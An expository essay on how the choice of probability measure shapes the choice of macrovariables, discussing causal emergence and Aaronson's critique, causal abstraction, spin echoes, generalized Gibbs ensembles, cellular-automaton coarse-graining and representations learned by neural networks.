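The number of heads is the better statistic for the first set, and the number of unlike neighbours is better for the second. Recording the frequencies of all six classes would require five averages and give the same values as the better single statistic, 1.88 and 3.63. The finer label satisfies the symmetry condition, but these data provide no reason to use it.

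Adding a statistic never raises the entropy of the model, so a fair comparison has to limit the number of statistics or penalize each one. *Minimax entropy* illustrates the first approach by finding the lowest entropy achievable with each number of pairwise correlations. Someone also has to choose which statistics to try. If the only candidates were the number of heads and the first coin, they would tie on the second set of data, and both would be useless.

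The model and the statistics now change together, as the definition of a self-consistent pair requires. But F no longer uses only the measure that G returns. It also compares the candidates against data that stay fixed, which lets the method reject a bad macrovariable. HTTH passed the sufficiency test perfectly, but matching its frequency in the second data set reduces the entropy by less than 0.01 bits.

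## Causal models in which the distribution is reset to suit the macrovariables

Minimax entropy tests every candidate statistic against the same data. The theory of causal emergence also ranks descriptions of a system, but it gives each description its own probability distribution. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory in 2013, claimed that causal relationships between macrostates can be stronger than those between the underlying microstates, so that a coarse description is sometimes better than a complete one. That would be a good reason to call some macrovariables natural, if the extra strength doesn't come from the change of distribution.

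### Effective information

The theory deals with interventions, in which somebody sets a system's state from outside instead of waiting for it to occur. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures causal strength by effective information, which is the mutual information between a uniformly chosen intervention and its effect one step later:

EI = I(X; X′), where X is each of the n states with probability 1/n

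The effective information is 2 bits if each of four states leads to a different successor with certainty, and zero if every state leads to each of the four with equal probability.

The distribution is uniform because mutual information depends on how often each state occurs as well as on the mechanism. A light switch that nobody touches shares no information with its bulb, even though it controls the bulb. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that fixing the input distribution makes the mutual information depend only on the transition probabilities.

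A uniform distribution requires a list of states, and each partition gives a different list. When Hoel moves from microstates to macrostates, he gives each macrostate equal probability, and he sets a macrostate by choosing uniformly among its microstates. This is a version of rule G, since the partition determines the measure. Choosing the partition with the most effective information is then a version of rule F.

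### Seven states that mix and one that stays put

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7, and from the eighth it always stays in the eighth. The natural partition puts the first seven states in one cell and the eighth in another, and the system never moves between the two cells.

| Description | Distribution over present states | Information about the next state |
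|---|---|---|
| Eight microstates | 1/8 each | 0.54 bits |
| Two macrostates | 1/2 each | 1 bit |
| Two macrostates | 7/8 and 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
| Eight microstates | 1/14 for each of the first seven, 1/2 for the eighth | 1 bit |

In the first row, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so its uncertainty is 3 bits. When the present state is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, seven times out of eight and zero otherwise, for an average of 2.46 bits. Knowing the present state therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.54 bits. Hoel compares this row with the second and concludes that the macrostates gain almost half a bit.

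The other two rows show that the gain comes from changing the distribution, since the information is the same at both levels when the distribution is held fixed. Carrying the original distribution up to the macrostates gives them probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8, and the information is again 0.54 bits. Choosing the microstates so that the two cells are equally likely gives 1 bit without any coarse-graining. Adding states that mix can make the ratio of macrostate to microstate information arbitrarily large. With 999 states that mix and one that stays put, a uniform distribution gives 0.011 bits for the microstates and still 1 bit for the two macrostates.

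Hoel's own explanation is close to this. He compares a system to a noisy communication channel, whose capacity is the most information it can carry under any input distribution. He writes that moving to a macroscale can "warp" the distribution of interventions and so use more of the capacity, though he accepts that no macro description can exceed it. But the microscopic transition probabilities determine that capacity, so choosing the right microscopic distribution can reach it without a macro description.

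In another of Hoel's examples, six of eight states jump to any of the eight at random and the other two stay put. The uniform distribution gives 0.63 bits. Leaving out the six noisy states, which Hoel counts as another kind of macro description, gives 1 bit. But the best distribution over all eight states gives about 1.25 bits. It gives the six noisy states a combined probability of about a fifth, because their effects usually reveal that the cause was one of the six.

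The two-cell partition in the first example is still a good one. It is strongly lumpable, and because the seven states behave identically, it keeps all the information that the microstate gives about the next state, whatever the distribution. Grouping the first four states together and the last four together keeps only 0.015 bits of that information under the uniform distribution. Effective information rules out this second partition, so the circularity between partition and measure isn't vicious, but a fixed measure would have ruled it out too. Resetting the measure only makes the good partition appear to gain information, when in fact it loses none.

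### Who chooses the distribution

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the argument "a normalization issue". He uses a variant in which the first seven states all lead to state 1, which also gives 0.54 bits. He argues that a fair comparison must obtain the macro distribution by adding up the micro probabilities in each cell. The microstate then always predicts at least as well as the macrostate, because the microstate determines the macrostate. The general result is called the data processing inequality.

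Hoel had anticipated part of this objection. He replied that in the formal theory the distribution comes from the experimenter who intervenes, and that nature may also drive a system with a distribution that suits a macro description. Aaronson answered that unknown interventions could produce many other distributions over macrostates.

Suppose an engineer attaches a lever to the eight-state system. One position sets state 8, and the other sets one of the first seven at random. If she uses the two positions equally often, the macrostates are equally likely, and she doesn't need to justify that by counting microstates. Hoel is right that this is a legitimate experiment. But her lever also sets the microstates, with the probabilities in the last row of the table, and they too carry 1 bit. His reply justifies the uniform distribution over macrostates, but not the comparison with a different experiment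 on the microstates.

There is reason to doubt that the uniform distribution over microstates is the right one, and Aaronson's objection doesn't imply that it is. Suppose better instruments revealed that the eighth state was really seven states that mix among themselves. The system would then have fourteen microstates, and a uniform distribution over them would give 1 bit. The causal emergence would vanish even though the two macrostates behaved exactly as before. This problem doesn't arise under Aaronson's rule, because there is no gain with either count.

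Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, consider three ways to choose the distribution. The first uses the long-run frequencies of the states. This makes a switch's causal power depend on how often its owner uses it, and implies that a system that always settles into a single state has no causal structure. The second weights all states equally, however far-fetched. If a friend forgets to water your plant, it gives equal weight to your friend watering it and the Queen of England watering it. The third, which they prefer as a compromise, considers only states similar to the actual one, so it requires a measure of similarity.

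They then tested a dozen measures of causation and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. The one exception they report is the average effective information under the long-run distribution, which never rises at the macroscale, and they credit Aaronson with pointing this out. They reply that effective information can still rise for individual transitions. This is true, but because the average doesn't rise, other transitions must then be stronger at the microscale.

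Some of the other measures rise for a reason unrelated to the distribution. One component of these measures is sufficiency, the probability of an effect given its cause. In the eight-state system, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/7, whereas the seven-state cell leads to itself with probability 1. The second effect is more probable because it is less specific. Judged by sufficiency alone, the best description would put every state in a single cell, so the measures also take account of whether other causes would have had the same effect.

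### Newer versions of causal emergence

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, agrees that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on assuming a uniform distribution. He still recommends one at each scale, on the grounds that nobody weights the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved. But he says that the new theory detects emergence without it. The new score adds two quantities, determinism and specificity, and subtracts 1:

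determinism = 1 − H(X′|X) / log₂ n

specificity = H(X′) / log₂ n

score = determinism + specificity − 1 = I(X; X′) / log₂ n

Determinism is high when each state has a predictable effect, and specificity is high when different states have different effects. As the last line shows, the score is the earlier mutual information divided by its maximum possible value for n states.

For the eight microstates with equal probabilities, the score is 0.54/3, or 0.18. If we carry that distribution up to the two macrostates, the score is 0.54/1, or 0.54. The score does rise without any change of measure, as Hoel says, but only because the divisor falls from 3 to 1, since the information is 0.54 bits in both cases.

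The division can also hide a loss of information. Hoel considers two groups of four states, in which each state at first leads to a random state in its own group. Both levels carry 1 bit, and the score rises from 0.33 for the microstates to 1 for the groups. He then makes each state increasingly likely to lead back to itself, until all eight always do. Both scores are now 1, which he interprets as the macroscale contributing nothing. But the microstates now carry 3 bits and the groups only 1, so grouping loses 2 bits that the equal scores don't reflect.

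In 2016, Hoel gave a reason to count the number of states. A switch with two positions and a dial with 256 can both control a light perfectly, but the switch carries 1 bit and the dial 8. Under the new score they are equal. Hoel responds that the size term is unnecessary once one analyses many scales together, and that anyone who wants a single best scale can put it back. The score is still useful as a measure of efficiency, much like Shalizi and Moore's criterion for emergence, but a more efficient description need not contain more causal information.

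In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) apply the score to every partition of a system and keep those that score higher than all the finer partitions leading to them. In a system with one source state, a cycle of two states and two possible end states, only five of the 52 partitions meet this condition. The partition into source, cycle and end states makes the largest contribution. Each partition still has its own uniform distribution.

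Jansma and Hoel object to carrying the micro distribution up to the macrostates because the result would be observational at the macroscale, whereas causal claims require something like a randomised trial. This seems mistaken, because an experimenter who chooses among the eight microstates at random also assigns the macrostates at random, with odds of seven to one. Unequal odds don't stop a trial from being randomised, just as a medical trial can randomly assign seven patients to a drug for every one it assigns to a placebo.

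Another criticism is that the macrostates may not follow a law of their own. Suppose state a leads to a or b with equal probability, b leads to a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and c leads only to itself. The microstates have 0.79 bits of effective information. Grouping a with b raises this to 0.85 bits, the highest value for any partition. But the probability of leaving the group is 0 from a and 0.1 from b, so the macro model's exit probability of 0.05 is correct only if a and b are equally likely.

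According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the original theory's method for choosing a partition ignored errors of this kind, and critics said that a distortion in the model was obscuring the system it described. Later versions also require the macrostates to predict the microstates to a set accuracy. Hoel's 2025 paper instead discards any partition whose predictions differ from the microscopic ones within five steps. Jansma and Hoel dropped this requirement and reported, without showing the data, that it made no significant difference to their results.

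Other recent work also derives the measure from the macrovariable. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) defines an intervention as the maximum-entropy distribution over microstates that gives the macrostates the desired probabilities. The paper calls this a "maximally unbiased probe", but in the eight-state system with equally likely macrostates, this distribution makes the eighth state seven times as probable as any other. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) divides effective information into what variables contribute individually and what they contribute only in combination. It also uses maximum-entropy interventions, so anyone comparing scales still has to state whether the distributions match.

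### Abstractions that must hold for every distribution

A distribution over microstates has two parts, the probabilities of the macrostates and the probabilities of the microstates within each one:

μ(x) = μ(m) μ(x | m)

Hoel and Aaronson disagree about the first part, μ(m). In the example with a, b and c, the macro model also depends on the second part, μ(x | m). This second dependence is the main concern of research on causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

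In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined when a high-level causal model is an exact transformation of a low-level one. Each model contains variables, equations that determine each variable from others, and a probability distribution over background conditions. The transformation is exact if intervening in the low-level model and then translating the outcome into high-level terms always gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the high-level model.

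Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that a convenient choice of distribution can make two unrelated models satisfy this definition. The models could describe a thermostat and an election. Beckers and Halpern give all the probability in each model to one background condition, and the only intervention they allow is to do nothing. Each model then has one possible outcome, and every state of either model can be translated into the single outcome of the other. The probabilities match, so each model counts as an exact transformation of the other.

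Their remedy is to require that for every low-level distribution, some high-level distribution makes the transformation exact. They call such a transformation uniform, and they prove that a transformation is uniform only if each low-level background condition has a high-level counterpart for which the two routes agree. A transformation can't meet this stricter definition by luck, because if the routes disagreed under even one condition, the transformation would not be exact for a distribution concentrated on that condition. Strong lumpability excludes accidental matches in the same way.

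The result still depends on which interventions one allows. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can run either of two advertisements. A high-level model records only each group's total vote and who won. This model is a uniform transformation of the voter-level model if the only interventions are to run or withhold advertisements. But if somebody could also change the third voter's vote, it isn't clear which intervention on a group total would correspond to that. They therefore give stricter definitions, in which the way states are translated determines how interventions are translated.

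### Different ways to raise a total

Many familiar macrovariables do not meet these strict requirements. Total cholesterol combines two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) respond by defining an intervention on a macrovariable to include a distribution over the microstates that have the chosen macro value.

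In the main example, a shop sells two products at different prices, and their sales are independent of each other. The owner wants to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. Suppose the prices are £10 and £2, the shop usually sells 100 of the expensive product and 300 of the cheap one each week, and the two products' sales vary equally from week to week.

| How the shop raises total sales | Average extra revenue per extra item |
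|---|---|
| Reproduces the mix of sales usually seen at the higher total | £6 |
| Advertises only the cheap product | £2 |
| Advertises only the expensive product | £10 |
| Opens in a new country with the same buying habits | £4 |

The first figure is also what the owner would find in past sales records. If she then advertises only the cheap product until she reaches a target total, each extra item brings in £2 instead of the expected £6. Such a mismatch between observation and experiment is normally a sign of confounding, where another factor influences both the supposed cause and its effect. Here there is no such factor, and the relation looks confounded only because she raised the total in a way that changed the usual mix of products. Zhu and colleagues also show the reverse, that a suitable choice of microstates can sometimes make a relation look unconfounded when the detailed variables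 are confounded.

They propose a default, which they call a natural macro intervention. It sets the total to some value t and gives the individual sales x the distribution that they normally have at that total. If nothing confounds individual sales and revenue, then

P(revenue | do(total = t)) = Σ P(revenue | x) P(x | total = t) = P(revenue | total = t)

where "do" marks an intervention and the sum runs over the possible sales x. Observation and experiment therefore agree. The owner doesn't need to know the detailed causal model, only that no confounding is present in it.

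Unlike the uniform distributions in causal emergence, this distribution comes from data. The partition into totals is given and the probabilities within each total are observed, so the derivation isn't circular. But the resulting law depends on the circumstances in which the data were collected. If the variance of the expensive product's sales became three times that of the cheap product's, the first figure in the table would rise from £6 to £8 with no change in prices.

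The result also holds for every macrovariable, so it doesn't help choose one. The owner could replace total sales with the number of expensive items minus the number of cheap ones, and a natural macro intervention on that variable would be unconfounded too. This resembles the maximum-entropy loop, in which every variable belonged to a self-consistent pair. A test that holds the macro value fixed and varies the microstates does exclude some variables. Total sales pass it only when the prices are equal.

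Zhu and colleagues mention maximum entropy as another possible default, though it too requires a reference measure. They regard equilibrium thermodynamics as a case where the defaults coincide. Whether an experimenter measures the volume of a gas or sets it with a piston, the microstates are uniformly distributed over those compatible with the macroscopic constraints. The defaults agree only after the gas has settled. Just after somebody pushes the piston in quickly, the gas has the new volume but still contains currents and pressure waves, so its microstates aren't distributed like those of an equilibrium gas at that volume.

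## Laboratory and computational tests of chosen macrovariables

After a gas is suddenly compressed, its currents die away and its volume is again enough to describe it. In some systems, however, the details that a macrovariable leaves out persist and later change its value. Predictions based on that macrovariable alone will then be wrong, and the errors can help identify the missing variable.

### A magnetisation that returns

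*The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered* (Lavis 2004) describes an experiment that Erwin Hahn did in 1950 on liquids whose molecules contain hydrogen. Each hydrogen nucleus behaves like a small magnet, called a spin. Hahn lined up the spins at right angles to a magnetic field, which made them rotate around the field's direction. The field was slightly stronger in some places than in others, so the spins rotated at different rates and soon pointed in all directions. The total magnetisation, the sum of all the spins, fell to nearly zero, as if the liquid had reached equilibrium. After a time τ, Hahn reflected every spin across the line along which they had all first pointed. At time 2τ the spins lined up again and the magnetisation returned.

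A spin that rotates at a rate ω has turned through an angle ωτ when the reflection occurs. The reflection changes this angle to −ωτ, and the spin then turns through another ωτ. Its angle at time 2τ is therefore zero for any ω.

Lavis simulated 500 spins with random rates between 0.75 and 1.25, and reflected them at time 100. The magnetisation per spin falls from 1 to small fluctuations around zero, typically about 0.03 in size for this many spins, and returns to 1 at time 200.

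Suppose the magnetisation is our only macrovariable. At time 100 it is close to zero, and under the maximum-entropy distribution for that value, the spins point in independent random directions. Reflecting random directions leaves them random, so this distribution predicts a magnetisation within about 0.03 of zero at time 200. The actual value differs from the prediction by about thirty times that amount.

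The entropy defined by the magnetisation is equally misleading. According to *Information in statistical physics*, it reaches its maximum, Nk ln 2 for N hydrogen nuclei, while the entropy of the complete state stays at zero. The order remains in the correlation between each spin's direction and the field strength at its location, which the magnetisation does not capture. Lavis also changed the rotation rates slightly after the reflection in a simulation, and the magnetisation did not return. So two samples can both have zero magnetisation but later behave quite differently.

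We can predict the magnetisation better if we also record the rotation rates. When Lavis calculates the entropy, he divides the directions into 100 intervals and the rates into 100, and counts the spins in each of the 10,000 cells. If we knew only these counts at the moment of the reflection, and assumed that the spins were spread evenly within each cell, we would predict a magnetisation of about 0.98 at time 200. This works because the rates of two spins in the same cell differ by at most 0.005, so the spins drift apart by at most half a radian in 100 units of time. If we waited ten times as long before the reflection, the same cells would give a prediction of only about 0.06, so we need to divide the rates more finely for longer experiments.

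### Whether the echo refutes coarse-graining

In 1959, the physicist John Blatt argued that the spin echo counts against coarse-graining. He took coarse-graining to rest on the claim that fine-grained measurements are impractical, and the echo shows that ordinary laboratory equipment can make use of fine-grained order. Frigg describes a later version of the objection by Katinka Ridderbos and Michael Redhead. In their model, the coarse-grained distribution has become uniform by time τ, so anyone who uses it to predict what happens next will expect the reflection to have no effect.

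Frigg reports the reply that equilibrium is a macroscopic concept, so a liquid in coarse-grained equilibrium is in equilibrium whatever its spins are doing. This may be the right use of the word, but it does not correct the prediction.

Lavis, in a more detailed defence, argues that we need coarse-graining because there has to be some boundary between the microscopic and macroscopic scales, not because our measurements are imprecise. No set of separate points is evenly spread at every scale, so we have to specify a scale before calling a distribution uniform. He also argues that the critics misapply coarse-graining by replacing the exact distribution with the coarse-grained one at time τ and continuing from there. The standard procedure follows the exact distribution throughout and coarse-grains it only to calculate the entropy at a given moment. The calculated entropy then rises before the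 reflection and falls afterwards, as the echo requires. Lavis accepts the fall because he regards the second law as highly probable, not certain.

This avoids false predictions from coarse-graining by not using it for prediction. It does not help someone who, like Robertson, wants to use the coarse variables to predict their own future. By that standard, the magnetisation alone is a poor macrovariable for this experiment.

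Another response is to change the macrostates. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) argues that macrostates should describe the spins together with the motion of the molecules that carry them, because the two become correlated during the experiment. With these macrostates, the entropy never falls during an echo. The echo itself is a reason to include the correlation, so this step isn't circular. But if we choose macrostates partly because their entropy never falls, we can't count that as independent evidence for the second law.

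### Gases that keep their velocities

The spins in Hahn's experiment hardly interact, so it may not be surprising that they retain information about their earlier state. *A quantum Newton's cradle* (Kinoshita, Wenger and Weiss, 2006) studies atoms that do collide. According to the science journalist Peter Weiss, crossed laser beams confined rubidium atoms in thousands of narrow tubes, with about a hundred atoms in each. A pulse from another laser split the atoms in each tube into two groups with different momenta, which then passed through each other repeatedly. The atoms' energies did not spread out even after collisions estimated to number in the thousands. In a talk on the experiment, Kinoshita reported that a similarly energetic gas in three dimensions reaches equilibrium after only a few collisions.

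The team named the experiment after the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls. Penn State explains that colliding balls in a line exchange momentum, but the set of momentum values stays the same. For example, suppose two atoms of equal mass have velocities of 3 and −1. After the collision, their velocities must add up to 2 to conserve momentum, and the squares of their velocities must add up to 10 to conserve energy. The only possible velocities are 3 and −1, in either order. In two or three dimensions, the atoms can also leave in new directions, so collisions can produce new speeds.

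If half the atoms move right at speed v and half move left at speed v, the maximum-entropy velocity distribution for their average energy is a bell curve, with about 38% of the atoms at speeds below v/2. But if collisions only exchange velocities, no atom will ever move that slowly. This example is a simplification, since the real atoms are quantum particles in a trap, but it shows why the average energy isn't enough to predict the distribution of velocities.

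Kinoshita and colleagues also let atoms tunnel between the tubes, so that collisions were no longer strictly one-dimensional, and the gas then moved towards equilibrium. This is good evidence that the one-dimensional motion had prevented it from equilibrating.

The usual remedy is a generalised Gibbs ensemble. It is the maximum-entropy distribution for the average values of all the relevant conserved quantities I₁, I₂ and so on:

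p ∝ exp(−λ₁I₁ − λ₂I₂ − …)

Physicists choose each multiplier λ so that the average of the corresponding conserved quantity matches its initial value. If energy is the only conserved quantity, the result is the ordinary distribution e^(−E/kT).

In *Experimental Observation of a Generalized Gibbs Ensemble*, Langen, Erne and colleagues (2014) tested whether describing a gas requires the extra terms. They split a one-dimensional gas of rubidium atoms lengthwise into two halves, let the halves evolve, and then made them interfere. The interference pattern shows the difference in quantum phase between the halves at each point along their length. They used about 150 repetitions to calculate how strongly the phase differences at any two points were correlated.

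They modelled the gas as a set of waves, or modes, each with a conserved amount of excitation. After one way of splitting the gas, a single temperature described all the modes well. They then changed the splitting so that modes symmetric about the centre of the gas received more excitation and antisymmetric modes received less. The correlations again became steady, but in a different pattern, with strong correlations between points at equal distances on either side of the centre. The table compares three descriptions of this steady state. The last column gives the reduced χ², which compares the model's errors with the expected measurement error and is close to 1 for a good model.

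| Model | kT as a fraction of the chemical potential | Reduced χ² |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all modes | 0.38 | about 25 |
| Two temperatures | 0.95 for symmetric modes, 0.33 for antisymmetric modes | about 6 |
| Separate excitation for each mode | varies | about 1 |

Langen and colleagues fitted the excitations to the steady state, and a model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better. Data they did not use in the fit provide stronger evidence. The same excitations also describe how the gas approached its steady state, and they correctly predict correlations between four, six and ten points. The individual fitted values are less certain because those for similar modes depend strongly on one another. Langen and colleagues conclude that the gas has at least two temperatures and probably many more.

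The experimenters needed only ten numbers, nine for the lowest modes and one for all the rest, instead of every conserved quantity. They got a similar figure by estimating how many modes their imaging could resolve, so a sharper camera might require more. After the original splitting, one temperature was enough. So although the dynamics determine which quantities are conserved, the number we have to record depends on the preparation and the instrument.

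Each of the three models is self-consistent in the sense of the maximum-entropy loop. If the single-temperature distribution were correct, we would need only the total energy to find the temperature. The measured correlations ruled that model out, and adding macrovariables also changed the measure, so an experiment can correct both choices together.

The theory still had to provide the list of candidate variables, and such a list can be incomplete. *Observation of a generalized Gibbs ensemble in photonics* (2025) reports such an ensemble in light, but also cites a theoretical study in which a generalised Gibbs ensemble failed for a chain of quantum spins.

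### A search through 256 rules

In a computer model, we can test candidate macrovariables without relying on a theory to suggest them. Israeli and Goldenfeld did this for the elementary cellular automata in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Each automaton is a row of black and white cells. At every step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the new colour for each of the eight possible colourings of these three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

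Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a function P that turns each block into one coarse cell. They required that the coarse cells follow a rule of their own:

P(row after N steps) = coarse rule applied once to P(row)

For example, rule 128 makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Let P turn a pair of cells into a black coarse cell only if both are black. Two steps later, a pair is black only if it and the pairs on either side were all black at the start. The coarse cells therefore follow rule 128 too.

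The equation has to hold exactly for every initial row, so the search used no probability measure. In this respect the condition resembles strong lumpability. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions of all these with black and white swapped. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would work for these too.

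It seems unlikely that they succeeded by chance. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the rules have a coarse description with two colours. A pair of cells has four possible states, and only about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules for four-state cells has such a description.

The number of possible functions grows very quickly with block size. With two-colour coarse cells, there are 14 non-constant functions for blocks of two cells and 65,534 for blocks of four. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked every such function for blocks of up to four cells, and used another method for coarse cells with more colours. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the two-colour search to blocks of seven cells. They found 56 new reductions of one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. Twenty rules still had no reduction.

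Israeli and Goldenfeld mapped which rules reduce to which others, but did not list how many functions achieve each reduction. Some rules have several coarse descriptions. Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, reduces to the simple rule 128 if P marks blocks of three black cells. It also reduces to a rule with 62 colours that keeps nearly all the detail of blocks of six cells. A small change to the starting row can affect an ever wider region of later rows without changing the simpler description. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that whether this detail is redundant depends on which coarse description we want.

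Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic, shows how such a search can correct a reasonable initial choice. Black cells are cars, and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. For blocks of two cells, the coarse description only needs to record the number of cars, which distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that this is not enough for larger blocks. A block of four cells can contain zero to four cars, which gives five possible counts. Their coarse description has six states, so it must separate some blocks that contain the same number of cars in different arrangements.

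Other solutions are valid but useless. In rule 110, which can carry out any computation, some sequences of five cells can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If P marks one of these sequences, the coarse row becomes blank after one step and stays blank, which satisfies the equation. Of the 56 new reductions that Song and Grochow list, 32 are of this type.

We could exclude descriptions with fewer than two persistent coarse colours without choosing a measure. Choosing among the remaining descriptions is harder. If we prefer the one that keeps the most information, for example, we need to know how often each block occurs, which depends on a probability distribution over starting rows. Israeli and Goldenfeld also restricted their search to blocks of adjacent cells, so they could not have found a macrovariable that depends on the whole row.

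### Summaries learned from supplied probabilities

Neural networks can search through far more functions than anyone could check one by one. In 2018, Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel trained a network to find coarse variables in standard models from statistical physics, such as a grid of magnetic spins. The network compressed a small block of the grid into a few numbers, and training adjusted the compression to keep as much information as possible about spins further away, so the researchers didn't have to choose which property of the block to use.

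Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained the network on samples of the grid in equilibrium, which a computer generates with probabilities proportional to e^(−E/kT), so the energy and temperature had already determined the measure. At a very high temperature the spins are almost independent, and the same method would find almost nothing worth keeping. The method applies rule F to a given measure. It can find a variable that nobody had considered, but it can't test whether the measure was a good choice.

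Wentworth's numerical work had a similar limitation. In 2021 he set out to write a program that would take a detailed simulation and return its natural abstractions. He started from a working method for linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus random noise. In such systems, a few numbers can summarise everything that matters far away. Suppose three quantities pass through ten layers, and each layer multiplies them by 0.99, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, then adds enough noise to restore their original spread. The last layer has 1.2 bits of information about the original value of the first quantity, 0.0006 bits about the second and less than a millionth of a bit about the third, so one number is a nearly complete summary.

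This result depends on the noise, because without it we could recover all three quantities exactly by reversing the multiplications. Whoever writes the linear model chooses the noise distribution, so the test starts from a measure and a set of layers.

Wentworth had hoped to treat chaotic systems as approximately linear within small regions of their behaviour, but found that this could not work. Chaos depends on trajectories that leave a small region and later return close to where they started, so an approximation inside the region can't show which information will be lost. Calculating the information directly is generally impractical because it requires averaging over huge numbers of possible noise values. The linear calculations show that low-dimensional summaries can exist and that a computer can find them, but they provide little evidence about gases, where chaos is supposed to cause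 most of the information loss.

### Networks trained on the same kind of data

Modern neural networks learn from data instead of from a formula for equilibrium, and they seem to arrive at similar summaries. Wentworth and Lorell argue that different networks largely converge on common internal representations, citing a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues and successful attempts to join parts of separately trained networks.

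We would expect this agreement if the networks had learned nearly the same distribution and it contained natural latents. But the translation theorem assumes a shared distribution, so agreement between networks trained on similar data can't show where that distribution came from. Text is an especially difficult case because most of it was written by people who already think in terms of temperature, trees and books. A network that learns these categories from text may only be recovering the macrovariables that the writers used.

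*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) shows how closely a network's summaries can follow the process that generated its data. It builds on an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained small language models on sequences from a process with hidden states. From the models' internal activity, they could read off the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. The causal states in the three-state chain represented beliefs of this kind.

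Jerpelea tested whether the same thing happens with more realistic text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state. At each token (a word or part of a word), it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model, the student, on the text alone.

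For comparison, Jerpelea trained two more students, one on text whose hidden state could jump between any two of the same eight states, and the other on text written without nudging. In the table, R² measures how well a linear formula applied to a student's activity reproduces the ideal observer's probabilities, with 1 being perfect. All three students were tested on the same documents, which followed the ring.

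| Training text | R² | Correct guesses of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state moves around a ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Hidden state jumps anywhere | 0.41 | 52% |
| No hidden state added | low | above chance |

The ideal observer, who knows how the text was made, guesses correctly 76% of the time. The first two students perform equally well on the part of each document before the hidden state first changes, where knowing the possible moves gives no advantage.

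Jerpelea also compared the students' average activity in each of the eight states. In an early analysis the averages formed a ring, but this could have happened just because the student's activity still reflected the previous state, which was always a neighbour. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only text from before the first change. The true order fitted the first student's activity best of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight states around a ring, and accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages. For the other two students, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

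The two students trained on nudged text had the same eight states in their training data, each lasting equally long on average. Only the probabilities of moving between states differed, and this changed how the students represented the states. So the representation depended on the training distribution, which Jerpelea had chosen.

### What a test of the distribution would need

A better test would keep the system fixed and vary how its data are collected. For example, researchers could train networks on the same simulated gas after several different preparations, and train others on data from different sensors. If the networks learned the same macrovariables each time, those variables would not depend much on any one data distribution. Each dataset would need to cover a wide enough range of microstates, since a network can't learn about states missing from its training data.

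The tests for lumpability suggest comparing networks trained on different preparations of the gas. If a partition is strongly lumpable, networks given only its cells will all learn the same probabilities of moving between them. Differences in these probabilities would therefore show that the coarse law depended on the measure.

The researchers would still control the data in this test. To test the loop itself, they could let each network choose what to measure next. One might start with a pressure sensor and another with a sensor for the positions of a few molecules. Each would use its current summaries to choose new sensors and new ways of preparing the gas, then learn from the results. If networks with very different starting points ended up with the same macrovariables, that would support Soto and Wentworth's expectation that agents who keep extending their senses converge. If each network's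 choices kept leading it back to the variables it started with, the circle between macrovariables and measures would be vicious in practice.
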